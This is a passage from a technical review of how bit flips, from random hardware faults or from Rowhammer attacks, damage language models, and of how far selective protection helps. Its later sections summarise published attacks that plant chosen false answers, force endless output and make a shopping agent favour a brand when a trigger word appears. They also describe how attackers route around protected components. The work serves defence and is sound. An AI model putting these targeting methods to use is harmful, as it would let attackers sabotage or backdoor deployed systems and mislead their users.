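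This could explain why critical bits gather in an early down-projection. Each column of the matrix multiplies one number from the widened list, and that number is huge for the column that creates the massive activation. If it is 500, a flip that changes any weight in the column by 0.1 adds an error of 50 to one channel of the residual stream. The same flip adds only 0.05 in a column where the number is 0.5. Each column has 4,096 weights in Llama-3.1-8B, so a single down-projection could easily hold dozens of critical bits. This is an inference, since the map by Guo and colleagues shows each bit's layer and component but not its column.

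The locations of super weights and massive activations do match. Mao and colleagues found that massive activations start in layer 1 in four of the six models they studied, including Llama-2-7B and a model that DeepSeek made by further training Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-2-7B, two columns of the down-projection are mostly responsible for the massive activations, and one of them contains the super weight. In the other two models, massive activations start in layer 2 (Ministral-3-3B) and layer 4 (QwQ-32B), which is still very early given QwQ-32B's 64 layers.

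The agreement with Almalky and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. They select the layer where the spread of activations changes most, and a massive activation changes it enormously. They would therefore almost certainly select the layer where massive activations begin, even if another layer were more fragile.

The few most dangerous weights are near the input, although faults in late layers can be worse on average. Huang and colleagues found that faults in the last few layers do more harm because later layers can correct early errors. But massive activations stay at almost the same size through the middle of the model, and attention in later layers depends on them. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first token normally receives 89% of the attention in layer 2. When Mao and colleagues forced channel 894 to a strongly negative value, the massive activations vanished and the first token's share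 dropped to about 46%.

Losing the massive activation explains only part of the damage. After removing the super weight from Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues restored the massive activation by hand. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity remained at 721. The super weight must do something else, perhaps through its effect on tokens that have no massive activation.

A list of super weights is also a poor guide to which bits are critical, because removing a weight, like masking a component, shows only whether the model needs it. Flipping a bit in an unimportant weight could still do harm if it changed the weight from 0.01 to 0.16 and the weight's input was very large.

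### Later tests of the idea

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal experiment in ten models. In five of these, they removed weights at the locations Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, for example, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000.

For the other five models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights instead, with no effect. Perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, stayed at 8.92. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), but removing them did no harm. They conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models. This goes further than their evidence, because they looked for the weights by size, while the original study looked for spikes in activations.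 Guo and colleagues found 52 critical bits in the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so this model does have weights that can break it if altered. Subramanian and colleagues' experiment does show that size alone is a bad way to find such weights.

The same paper checked whether the location of the spikes depends on the text. Across 1,000 passages, the same nine positions in the down-projections of OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes every time. This supports the claim that the weak points belong to the model rather than the text, but the nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12 of 16, so they are not all near the input. Yu and colleagues write that super weights are always in an early layer, yet one of the four that their published directory lists for OLMo-7B is in layer 24 of 32. Protecting only the first few layers would leave that one exposed.

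*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* looks for a way to predict the spikes from the weights alone. It reports that each layer's singular directions, which are the input directions the layer stretches most, predict where the size of a token's vector increases sharply. A defender could use such a prediction to choose which layers to examine first, but would still need fault injection to find the dangerous weights in them.

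Importance also seems to be concentrated in mixture-of-experts models, a newer type of model that replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* found that a very small number of experts are pivotal. However, an expert is far larger than the single weights that Yu and colleagues removed. The mechanism may also differ, since Mao and colleagues studied only models without experts.

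### The case of Gemma

Gemma fits this explanation least well. Wang and colleagues suggested that outliers partly explain the lower vulnerability of Gemma-2-2B, but they left this hypothesis for future work to test and did not compare outliers across their three models.

Evidence from the newer Gemma-3 suggests that large activations alone don't make a model fragile. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes activations in Gemma-3 so large that they exceed the limit of the FP16 number format, about 65,500, and become infinities. If large activations were enough, Gemma-3 should be among the most fragile models. Yet in the INT8 version of Gemma-3-12B, Guo and colleagues found critical bits only in the small components left in BF16.

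Most of these components are normalisation layers, which also produce Gemma-3's huge activations. A normalisation layer multiplies each channel by its own weight, which is the same for every token. A flip in one of these weights can therefore inflate a channel at every token. This would make normalisation layers the most likely location of Gemma-3's weak points, but it does not explain why those points cluster in layers 11 to 17.

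If the same is true of Gemma-2-2B, its apparent robustness could partly result from where researchers searched. At least two of the five methods Wang and colleagues used searched only attention and MLP matrices, so neither could have found a critical bit in a normalisation layer.

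## Does selective protection work against random hardware faults?

Targeted hardening is most likely to work against random faults. Soft errors strike at random, so protecting the few components that cause most of the damage could be enough, even if dangerous bits remain elsewhere.

### Coverage

The usual measure of success is coverage, the share of all expected damage that falls on the protected components.

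Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, used this measure to decide which parts of eleven image-recognition networks to protect. They estimated the damage from each part as a product of two chances:

expected damage = chance that a fault starts in this part × chance that it spoils the final output

They assumed that the chance of a fault hitting a component is proportional to the number of multiplications it performs. Suppose one component does 10% of a model's work and 6% of the faults there spoil the output, while another does 60% of the work and only 1% of its faults do. Both contribute the same expected damage (0.10 × 0.06 = 0.60 × 0.01), but duplicating the first takes a sixth as much computation, so a defender with limited computation to spare should protect it first.

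Coverage of 90% leaves a tenth of the failures, and 99% leaves a hundredth. Going from 90% to 99% cuts failures tenfold, just as going from zero to 90% does, so the two steps are worth the same for a safety-critical system. Mahmoud and colleagues reached 90% coverage in one small network, SqueezeNet, by duplicating less than 30% of the computation. Across all the networks they studied, 30% of the feature maps (the grids of values that a network's filters produce) accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs on average.

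### Ways to protect part of a model

The simplest protection is duplication, in which the hardware does the same computation twice and compares the results. It works for any kind of computation, but its overhead is high. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) measured a performance overhead of 20% to 132% for duplicated hardware in an AI accelerator. The overhead was lower for large processors that had idle capacity.

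Checksums add much less overhead, and they suit transformers because most of a transformer's work is multiplying matrices. Suppose the input matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Adding the rows of A gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by B gives (62, 72), which must equal the sum of the rows of C. If a fault turns the 50 into 54, the rows of C add up to (62, 76) instead, so there is an error in the second column.

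A second check finds the row that contains the error. The numbers in each row of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those sums gives 41 and 93, the correct row sums for C. The rows of the damaged C add up to 41 and 97, so the error is in the second row. Together, the two checks show which number is wrong and that it is 4 too high, so the computer can subtract 4 or redo the calculation.

The first check cannot detect a weight that was already wrong in memory. If the 8 in B had become a 9, the rows of C would add up to (62, 78), and multiplying (4, 6) by the damaged B would also give (62, 78). The second check detects this error if the computer calculated the sums 11 and 15 before the fault. Huang and colleagues describe the first check, so their method needs some other protection for stored weights.

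Ordinary matrix checksums also don't cover softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) presents a single checksum for the whole attention calculation, including softmax. The checksum adds 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

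Error-correcting memory protects stored data by keeping a few extra bits with each block. Current GPU memory has two extra bytes for every 32 bytes of data. *RangeGuard* (2026) uses these extra bytes to record the range each value should fall in. It corrects values that fall outside their range and ignores smaller errors. Llama-3.2-1B, which can lose much of its accuracy from one badly placed bit flip, kept working with this protection when one bit in a million was wrong.

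Designers can also apply strong correction to certain bit positions only. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) found that random flips in the exponent bits of Llama-3.1-8B quickly destroyed its accuracy, while flips in the fraction bits at the same rate did little harm. The proposed memory stores bits of the same position together, so that strong correction can cover the exponents and skip most of the rest. In GPU registers, Chai and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit gave a wrong output without warning in up to 24% of runs, against less than 1% for the low-order bits. Bit position separates harmful faults from harmless ones more sharply than any map of components or layers, so it is probably the best guide to protecting memory selectively.

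### The weakest components and layers

For errors in computation, a defender has to choose which components to protect. The output head was the most vulnerable component in every model Chai and colleagues tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors that reached the head's output spoiled the final text. The share was mostly between 3% and 6% for attention and MLPs, and usually below 2% for normalisation layers.

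Normalisation scored low, even though the critical bits in Gemma-3 probably lie there, because the GPU faults corrupted a value only once, as it passed through. The Gemma-3 flips are in stored weights, so they affect every token until someone reloads the model.

The scores leave out size, but for Qwen3-0.6B it is possible to estimate roughly what protecting the head would achieve. Its head has 151,936 × 1,024 weights, about 26% of the model. Suppose that faults strike in proportion to the number of weights, which is reasonable while a model generates one token at a time, and that 5% of errors in the rest of the model spoil the output. Then

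coverage = (0.26 × 0.18) ÷ (0.26 × 0.18 + 0.74 × 0.05) ≈ 56%

Protecting a quarter of the model would remove more than half of the expected damage. In larger models the head is a smaller share of the model (about 6.5% in Llama-3.1-8B), so protecting it takes fewer resources, but protecting it alone also helps less.

The router of a mixture-of-experts model, which picks the experts for each token, is a more extreme case. Huang and colleagues report that a single error there can send a token to the wrong experts and badly damage the output. Because the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights, random faults rarely hit it, but protecting it also adds almost no overhead.

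The layers to protect are harder to identify. Chai and colleagues measured an error rate near 0.3 in layer 0 of Llama-3.2-3B, with much lower rates in the middle and later layers. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, no layer reached 0.1. They conclude that larger models keep the same pattern with higher peaks. The Qwen3 models fit this conclusion less well because one peak is at layer 18 in the smaller model and at layer 24 in the larger, although both have 28 layers.

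Other studies disagree about which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues found the last three or four layers weakest, while Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, found early layers somewhat more vulnerable in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The timing of the faults may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues injected errors while the model was reading its prompt, when an error in an early layer can corrupt what every later layer stores about the text. Huang and colleagues injected a single error while the model was producing its first token.

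That stored information, called the KV cache, has its own irregular pattern of vulnerability across layers. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits in Phi's cache, the model scored 82.5% on ARC, the school science test, if the flips were in layer 8 and 73.3% if they were in layer 9. The pattern also changed with the task and the model, so a defender could not rely on protecting layer 9 in every case.

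Researchers agree much more about which matrices are weakest. Huang and colleagues compared the parts of each model's last layer on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Faults in the down-projection did the most damage, cutting accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8% in Phi, from 82.1% to 72.1% in DeepSeek's 7B chat model and from 85.0% to 74.6% in Gemma-7B. The matrix that widens the list at the start of the MLP was the most robust. They attribute the difference to the matrices' shapes, because widening spreads an error over many numbers while narrowing concentrates it.

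Xie and colleagues also found the down-projection highly sensitive, along with the matrix that produces attention's output, but they give a different reason. Both matrices add their results directly to the residual stream, which then goes through a normalisation layer. In Llama models, this layer divides each number in a list by the list's root mean square, a measure of how large the numbers typically are, so one large error can shrink all the others to nearly zero. For example, the root mean square of (1, −1, 1, −1) is 1. If an error turns the last number into 100, the root mean square becomes about 50, and the other three numbers shrink from 1 to 0.02 in size.

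This second explanation seems better, because the attention output matrix in Llama-2-7B does not reduce the dimension of its input and is still one of the most sensitive matrices. The choice of explanation hardly matters to a defender, who would protect the same two matrices in either case.

### How much accuracy selective checksums recover

Huang and colleagues tested this recommendation by applying checksums only to matrices that narrow the list or keep its width, such as those two. They estimate that this would recover 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy, based on four tasks and three models. The lowest result was for Gemma on programming problems, and the highest was for Phi on mathematical word problems.

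The sizes of the matrices determine how much work has to be protected. If the attention output matrix in Phi counts as 3 units of work, the matrix that prepares attention's inputs counts as 9, the widening MLP matrix as 16 and the down-projection as 8. The two protected matrices, the attention output and the down-projection, do 11 of these 36 units, or 30.6% of the work. The figures for DeepSeek and Gemma are 30.6% and 32.1%. Protecting these matrices recovers more than the roughly 31% of lost accuracy expected if damage were spread in proportion to work, so the damage is concentrated in them.

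However, the study injected these faults inside the layers, and its overhead figures leave out the output head. A defender who relied on this result alone would leave the output head unprotected, though Chai and colleagues found it to be the most vulnerable component. The study also measures overhead in arithmetic operations, but a language model's running time depends largely on how fast the hardware can move data.

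In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) measured how much checksums on every linear layer slowed three Qwen2.5 models, and found that they added about 6% to 13% to running time. If the added time is proportional to the amount of work checked, the selective version would add about 2% to 4%. That saving would be useful to a company running thousands of GPUs, but whether it justifies leaving the model exposed to 10% to 20% of the damage depends on what the model is for.

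Protection can also be limited to certain stages of inference. Computation faults do the most harm while the models produce their first token. Faults while they read the prompt lower scores by only 0.9 points on BoolQ and 2.3 on programming problems, and faults during later tokens lower them by 0 and 0.4 points. Huang and colleagues therefore had the model generate its first token twice and start again if the two copies differed. This caught 82% of the harmful faults from the prompt and first-token stages and delayed the first token by 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the KV cache, which both copies share, so both came out wrong in the same way.

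Another of their proposals, running Phi's down-projections in INT8, which limits the size of any error, looks less practical. With a fault in every run, it raised accuracy on ARC from 81.8% to 83.0%, but without faults it lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 84.4%. The change improves average accuracy only if faults occur during at least 39% of answers, and soft errors are far rarer than that.

### Flatter maps and cheaper checks

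Selective protection saves less when sensitivity is spread evenly across components. Suppose a model has ten components that each require the same overhead to protect. If the worst three cause 70% of the damage, protecting them gives 70% coverage for 30% of the overhead of full protection. If each component causes a tenth of the damage, protecting three gives only 30% coverage, and reaching 90% requires protecting nine.

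Vulnerability seems to be spread more evenly in transformers than in the image classifiers for which engineers developed selective protection. Layers differ less in vision transformers than in ResNets, which Xue and colleagues attribute both to the similar amount of computation in each layer and to attention, which combines information from the whole image. In ResNets, errors in the centre of the input image did the most harm, because the object is usually there, while in vision transformers the sensitive regions were scattered.

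Vulnerability was much less even within the layers. In all four transformers, the MLPs were the most fragile part, much more so than attention, even though attention also does a lot of computation. The researchers attribute attention's resilience to softmax, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1. As in the language models, choosing what to protect by matrix type should therefore work better than choosing by depth.

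Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *ALBERTA*, calculated the overhead of selective protection in two vision transformers, DeiT-base and the smaller DeiT-tiny. They used the same definition of expected damage as Mahmoud and colleagues and flipped bits in 102,400 tests. In DeiT-base, flips in 22 of the 50 layers they tested never changed the answer, counting each matrix as a separate layer. The prediction head, which picks the image's label, accounted for nearly half of the wrong answers.

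| Model | Protection | Coverage | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | Duplicating the weakest parts | 90% | under 30% |
| DeiT-base | Duplicating the weakest layers | 90% | about 40% |
| DeiT-tiny, apart from the head | Duplicating the weakest layers | 90% | about 49% |
| DeiT-tiny, apart from the head | Duplicating the weakest layers | 99% | about 94% |
| DeiT-base and DeiT-tiny | Checksums | over 99% | under 0.2% |

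The first row is from Mahmoud and colleagues and the rest are from Liu and colleagues. In DeiT-tiny, selective duplication covers 90% of the damage with about half the overhead of duplicating the whole model, which is less than it would need if vulnerability were spread evenly. But covering the last few percent adds almost as much overhead as covering everything before them, and at 99% coverage the defender might as well duplicate the whole model.

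Checksums affect the case for selective protection more than any improvement in the vulnerability map could. Finding the right 40% to protect saves a lot of work when full protection adds 100%, but there is little reason to leave anything out when it adds only 0.2%. The 0.2% figure comes from counting operations, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues timed a real system and measured 6% to 13%. That difference in method probably explains most of the gap, since checksums need little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory.

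Altenbernd and colleagues also tested a check that needs even less computation. It compares each number in a matrix product with the largest value the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality allows, which is the length of the input row times the length of the weight column. In four dense language models (those without experts), the check detected 99% as many faults as checksums did and added less than 5% to running time. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the figure was only 55%, because small errors that stay within the limit can still change which expert the router selects. The router is therefore one place where a defender should use checksums instead, and where a sensitivity map remains useful even when protecting the whole model takes little computation.

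Maps can also help designers decide which errors to correct. Xie and colleagues check every matrix product but redo a calculation only if its errors are large or frequent enough to matter for that kind of matrix. They designed this for chips that save energy by running at low voltage, which causes frequent errors. Their method cut the resulting rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used up to 36% less energy than earlier methods.

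Xue and colleagues use their maps to direct repairs, starting with the most vulnerable layers. A standard checksum can correct only one error in a row or column, so it fails when errors are frequent. They therefore divide large matrices into blocks, each with its own check, so that most blocks contain at most one error. This restored most of the accuracy even when unprotected models had lost more than 50%. It worked about as well as triplicating whole layers, with far less computation.

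### What checksums miss

The coverage figures for checksums hold only if the check detects the error. In INT8 arithmetic, it always detects a single wrong value. Floating-point formats such as BF16 round their results, so the two sums the check compares differ slightly even without an error. The defender therefore has to set a tolerance, and the check does not detect errors smaller than that.

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, explains that the textbook formula for this tolerance does not work for BF16 matrices of the size language models use. Khosla instead measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free products of random matrices and set the tolerance so that about one product in a million would cause a false alarm. The check then caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%) and none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits. It therefore missed the 90% target for exponent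 bits that Khosla had set before collecting any data.

Most of the missed errors are probably too small to matter. In DeiT-base, Liu and colleagues' checksums missed only 31 of the 3,890 errors that changed the model's answer. However, they assumed that another mechanism would handle values outside their normal range, and they counted only changes in an image's label. Altenbernd and colleagues counted any change in the generated text, and found that some flips in low fraction bits changed it without triggering either of their checks. This happened partly because the model rereads a corrupted KV cache entry for every later token.

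The worst result for checksums comes from real hardware. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 production machines already known to corrupt data silently. Ma and colleagues think the errors were small enough to be mistaken for rounding errors. Nearly all the other results come from simulated bit flips, many of which cause enormous errors, so those results may overstate how well checksums would work in a data centre.

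### Assumptions about where faults strike

Most of these experiments inject a single fault at a random place and assume that the next one will occur somewhere unrelated. But a defective chip can corrupt many calculations in a row. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this could make selective checking more effective. If a faulty unit corrupts 5% of a model's matrix products at random, checking 31 out of every 100 has a 1 − 0.95^31, or about 80%, chance of including at least one bad result. The checks would soon show that the machine needs replacing, although some answers would still be wrong.

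A sensitivity map also depends on the data used to produce it. Liu and colleagues warn that their ranking of layers comes from one set of images, and that their coverage figures are only approximate for a model retrained for another task. A defender who relies on selective protection should therefore repeat the measurements after retraining.

Every coverage figure depends on the assumption that protecting one component does not change the chance of a fault in another. This assumption is safe for soft errors, because radiation and voltage swings do not depend on which components are protected. Duplicating the output head, for example, does not make a particle more likely to hit layer 12. The assumption fails for an attacker, who can search the components left unprotected.

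## Does protecting the most sensitive component stop a deliberate attacker?

Guo and colleagues tested this by searching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for critical bits twice. The second search excluded the model's weakest component, the down-projection of layer 1, where the first search had found many of the critical bits.

### The exclusion experiment

Leaving a matrix out of the search has the same effect as protecting it perfectly. The attacker can still study the whole model, but searches for bits to flip only outside that matrix. The experiment therefore simulates a defence-aware attacker, who knows about the protection and searches again with it in place.

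The new search shortlisted 100 flips from the rest of the model. Eighteen were critical, mostly in the down-projection of layer 0, and a single flip could still cut accuracy to nearly zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is not confined to one layer or component, and that protecting one part alone "may not substantially improve robustness".

Guo and colleagues are clearly right that the vulnerability is not confined to the excluded matrix, but the same numbers suggest that it is still highly concentrated there. The original search found 52 critical bits with MMLU and 59 with film reviews. They don't say which test they used in the exclusion experiment, but it makes little difference here. Both searches rank flips by the same score, so if they used the same sample questions, the new shortlist contains every flip from the old one that lay outside the excluded matrix, plus others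 to replace those inside it. In that case, at most 18 of the original critical bits were outside the matrix. At least 34 of 52 (or 41 of 59) were therefore inside, so about two-thirds or more were in a matrix with 0.7% of the model's weights.

The down-projection of layer 0 is the same size and holds more than half of the 18 bits found later, so together the two matrices hold at least about 85% of the known critical bits in 1.5% of the weights.

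Guo and colleagues don't report a third search with both matrices protected. If such a search found only one or two critical bits, protecting a handful of matrices might leave an attacker with almost no critical bits to target. If it found another 18 in layer 2, protecting matrices one by one would look hopeless. The published result is compatible with either outcome. It also gives only a minimum for the number of critical bits left, because the shortlist stops at 100 flips.

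The two matrices may be linked. Mao and colleagues found that massive activations in a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B start in layer 1, where the MLP roughly squares one input value. The down-projection of layer 0 adds its result to the residual stream shortly before that, so a flip there could alter the value that layer 1 squares. A 10% error in that value would change the massive activation by about 21%, since 1.1² = 1.21. Nobody has tested whether this explains the 18 bits. If it does, the two matrices are parts of one weak point, and protecting only one would make little sense.

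### The same protection against random and chosen faults

In the earlier example, a model had 100 equally harmful critical bits, 60 of them in one matrix. Suppose that matrix is component A, the other 40 bits are split between components B (20), C (15) and D (5), and the defender protects the components in that order.

| Protected components | Critical bits left | Random damage removed | Worst damage from one chosen flip |
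|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% | Model ruined |
| A | 40 | 60% | Model ruined |
| A and B | 20 | 80% | Model ruined |
| A, B and C | 5 | 95% | Model ruined |
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 100% | None |

A defender who can afford to protect only three components should do so if the threat is radiation, but should look for another kind of defence if the threat is an attacker who can flip any one bit.

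Flips outside the excluded matrix were still enough to cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy to nearly zero. Protecting A would stop the worst an attacker could do in a model where flips in A were ruinous but flips elsewhere lowered accuracy by only a few points.

Protecting the layer 1 down-projection might not remove two-thirds of the random damage, because the search by Guo and colleagues leaves out the very large weight changes that soft errors can cause.

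### Limits on what an attacker can flip

Rowhammer works only on memory cells that leak charge easily, and a given cell usually flips in only one direction. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of being able to flip any particular critical bit, independently of the others. If the model has 50 critical bits, the chance that the attacker can reach at least one is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

If protection leaves only 20 critical bits, the chance is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. These numbers are close to the 52 and 18 critical bits in the two Llama searches. The worst possible damage is unchanged, but the attacker is less than half as likely to be able to cause it.

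The size of this benefit depends heavily on how much of the memory the attacker can flip:

| Chance that the attacker can flip a given bit | Chance of reaching at least one of 50 critical bits | Chance of reaching at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 87.8% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When flippable bits are very rare, an attacker's chance of success is almost proportional to the number of critical bits. The attacker is then much like a random fault, and protecting 60% of the critical bits reduces the risk by about 60%. The same protection makes hardly any difference when flippable bits are common.

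In *TFL* (2026), the same three researchers, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, measured this on real memory. They found 5.49 million flippable bits in a test computer with two 4-gigabyte modules of DDR3, an older type of memory. That is about one bit in 12,500, or 0.008%. If the model's weights sat at random places in this memory, this case would fall near the top row of the table, and an attack would almost always fail.

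However, attackers don't have to accept a random arrangement. In this study, they influenced where the computer stored the model, so that the bits they wanted to change sat in cells they already knew how to flip. With millions of such cells to choose from, an attacker with that control is probably close to the case in the bottom row. Removing that control could therefore help a defender more than protecting another matrix, and would also make protecting a matrix more worthwhile.

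The calculation can be too optimistic for two other reasons. An attacker may be able to try several machines, each with its own pattern of flippable cells. With a 1% chance per bit and ten machines, the chance of success on at least one machine is about 99% with 50 critical bits and still 87% with 20. The bits may also not be independent. If all 50 lie in a stretch of memory that the attacker can reach either completely or not at all, protecting 30 of them doesn't change the attacker's chance of success.

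### Protecting the output head

An attacker may want to change a model's behaviour subtly rather than break it. *TFL* describes an attack that makes a model give a chosen false answer to certain questions while otherwise behaving more or less normally. In the main test, the aim was to make Alibaba's Qwen3-8B name the wrong person as the first president of the United States and the wrong mountain as the world's highest.

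The search for these flips usually covers only the output head, because the head directly sets the score of every possible next token. Guo and colleagues therefore tried protecting the head and searching everywhere else, and also protecting everything except the head. The table gives the number of flips the attack used and the model's score afterwards on DROP, a reading comprehension test.

| Protected part of Qwen3-8B | Flips, INT8 | Flips, BF16 | DROP score, INT8 | DROP score, BF16 |
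|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 4 | 71 | 74 |
| Everything except the head | 4 | 3 | 76 | 71 |
| The head | 17 | 5 | 73 | 48 |

Protecting the head did not stop the attack, which still succeeded every time. Guo and colleagues say that it required "slightly" more flips, which is accurate for BF16 but not for INT8, where the number rose from 3 to 17. If each flip works 90% of the time and the attacker has no substitutes for those that fail, an attack that needs 3 flips succeeds in 73% of attempts, and one that needs 17 flips succeeds in 17%.

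In BF16, protecting the head instead made the attack do more damage to the model's reading and arithmetic. After the attack, the reading score was 48 with the head protected and 74 without, and accuracy on mathematical word problems was 65% rather than 85%. The attack is meant to go unnoticed, but users might well notice such a sudden decline.

The flip counts are imprecise because the search chooses one flip at a time and can miss a smaller set that would work. In BF16, it used four flips when searching the whole model and three when searching only the head, even though the three-flip solution was available in both cases. The gap was larger in a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, where the search used 7 flips in the head alone but 36 in the last quarter of the model, which should include the head. A difference between four flips and five therefore means very little, and a better search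 might break the protected INT8 model with far fewer than 17.

### A different weak point for each aim

Which component is most sensitive also depends on the attacker's goal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an early down-projection is the best target for destroying the model's accuracy, while the output head is a convenient place to plant a false answer.

*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to waste the operator's money by making a model write until it reaches its length limit, which uses far more computation than a normal reply. A model stops when it chooses a special end-of-reply token, and one row of weights in the output head sets that token's score. The researchers searched only that row for bits to flip. In Llama-3-8B, one bit flip there made the replies to all 100 test prompts reach the limit of 2,048 tokens, up from an average of 260. In ten models, between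 one and four flips were enough to make at least 90% of replies reach the limit.

Because the attack changes only this row, protecting every down-projection in the model would not prevent it. Protecting the row itself would, and that means protecting only 4,096 of Llama-3-8B's eight billion weights. The attacker could still look for another way to achieve the same effect, as happened when Guo and colleagues protected the output head of Qwen3-8B.

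Yan and colleagues retrained three models to displace the known critical bits, but this had little effect. Between 81% and 94% of replies still ran to the limit, down from 99% or 100%, probably because further training changes the weights in the row without changing what the row does.

A sensitivity map that measures lost accuracy would probably miss this row, because a model that writes too much can still answer correctly. A defender therefore needs a separate map for each kind of harm that matters, and may have several "most sensitive" components to protect.

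### Blocking known critical bits

Protection can also cover individual bits instead of whole components. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on shopping agents, language models that search for products and choose between them over several steps. Their attack makes an agent recommend a certain brand whenever the customer's request contains a particular word, such as "sneakers". With up to 50 bit flips, it succeeded in 92.6% to 99.2% of cases on six models stored in an 8-bit format.

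They then gave the defender the unrealistic advantage of knowing exactly which bits the attack ranked as most critical and being able to make them impossible to flip. Blocking 50 of these bits lowered the attack's success rate by an average of one percentage point, blocking 75 by about two, and blocking 100 by about three and a half. The lowest success rate for any model was 90.5%.

The attack was allowed 50 bit flips. When the defender blocked that many critical bits, the attack found others that worked almost as well. Even after the defender blocked 100 bits, enough useful targets remained for the attack to succeed on every model.

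This is strong evidence against blocking a short list of known bits, but weaker evidence against protecting whole components. An 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B has about 64 billion bits, and a single down-projection has about 470 million, so blocking 100 bits protects very little of either. Blocking one bit may not make its weight safe, because an attacker who can't flip the bit that changes the weight by 64 steps can still flip the next bit and change it by 32.

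The success rate is also a poor measure of how much harder the attack became. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack on the undefended model reached nearly its full success rate after about 40 of its 50 flips. If blocking 100 bits had raised the number needed from 40 to 48, the success rate after 50 flips would hardly have changed. Counting the flips needed to reach, say, 90% success would have shown whether the defence had this effect.

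The attacker's search method mattered far more than whether the most critical bits were blocked. When Wang and colleagues blocked the 100 most critical bits in Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate fell only from 97.3% to 95.0%. It fell from 97.3% to 27.7% when they replaced their search with a simple ranking by gradient.

### Several rounds of protection

The best evidence that protecting weights can make a language model progressively harder to attack comes from Almalky and colleagues. They searched Mistral-7B-v0.3 for vulnerable weights and counted the bit flips needed to break it. They then protected those weights and searched again, and ran a third search with the weights from both earlier searches protected. Each search required more flips than the last.

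This result differs from the exclusion experiment's partly because the two groups asked different questions. Guo and colleagues looked for single flips that could ruin the model, so the number needed was still one after they protected the most sensitive matrix. Almalky and colleagues built up sets of flips, so they could see the number needed rise.

However, their attacker is weak. The method searches only one layer, so the defender can make progress by protecting only that layer's weights. An attacker who knew about the defence would move to another layer or use another method.

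In their comparison of five search methods on an earlier version of Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues found that 62 of the 64 bits chosen by the evolutionary search could each halve exam accuracy, but only one of the 64 chosen by Almalky and colleagues' activation method could. A bit does the same damage whichever method picks it, so the two lists share at most one of these harmful bits. A defender who blocked all 64 bits from the activation method would therefore leave at least 61 of the harmful bits from the evolutionary search unprotected.

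The defender's search therefore has to be at least as good as the attacker's. Guo and colleagues give another example, in an INT8 version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Earlier methods needed at least three flips to ruin its MMLU accuracy, but their own method found 39 single flips that were each enough. A defender who relied on the earlier methods would have believed that one flip could do little harm. Search methods are also still improving, so a model that withstands every known search today may not withstand future ones. *FlipLLM* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find critical bits in models too large for older methods to search in a reasonable time.

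Researchers have taken repeated protection furthest in image classifiers. *DNN-Defender* (2023) describes a defence that regularly moves the memory rows holding chosen bits, so an attacker cannot disturb the same row for long enough to flip a bit. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence keeps targeting the protected bits and achieves nothing. The defence faces a much harder test from an attacker who knows to skip those bits and look for others.

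In VGG-11, a fairly small classifier, raising the number of protected bits from 2,000 to 8,000 forced the defence-aware attacker to make about six times as many further flips to do the same damage. With 24,000 bits protected, the attacker could still damage the model, but carefully chosen flips did no more harm than random ones.

It is unclear whether a defender could get this far with a language model. Image classifiers are often harder to break to begin with. The same paper cites an attack that needed 20 flips to cut the accuracy of ResNet-20, another classifier, from 92% to 11%, whereas one flip is enough for many language models. Removing most of the weak points can stop an attacker who needs 20 of them at once, but the defender has to remove nearly all of them if one is enough.

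A defence like this can't move every row in time. The paper puts the defence's limit at 7,000 to 55,000 targeted bits, depending on how easily the memory's bits flip. A language model has billions of bits, so the defender would also need a sensitivity map to choose which ones to protect.

### Insufficient or useless

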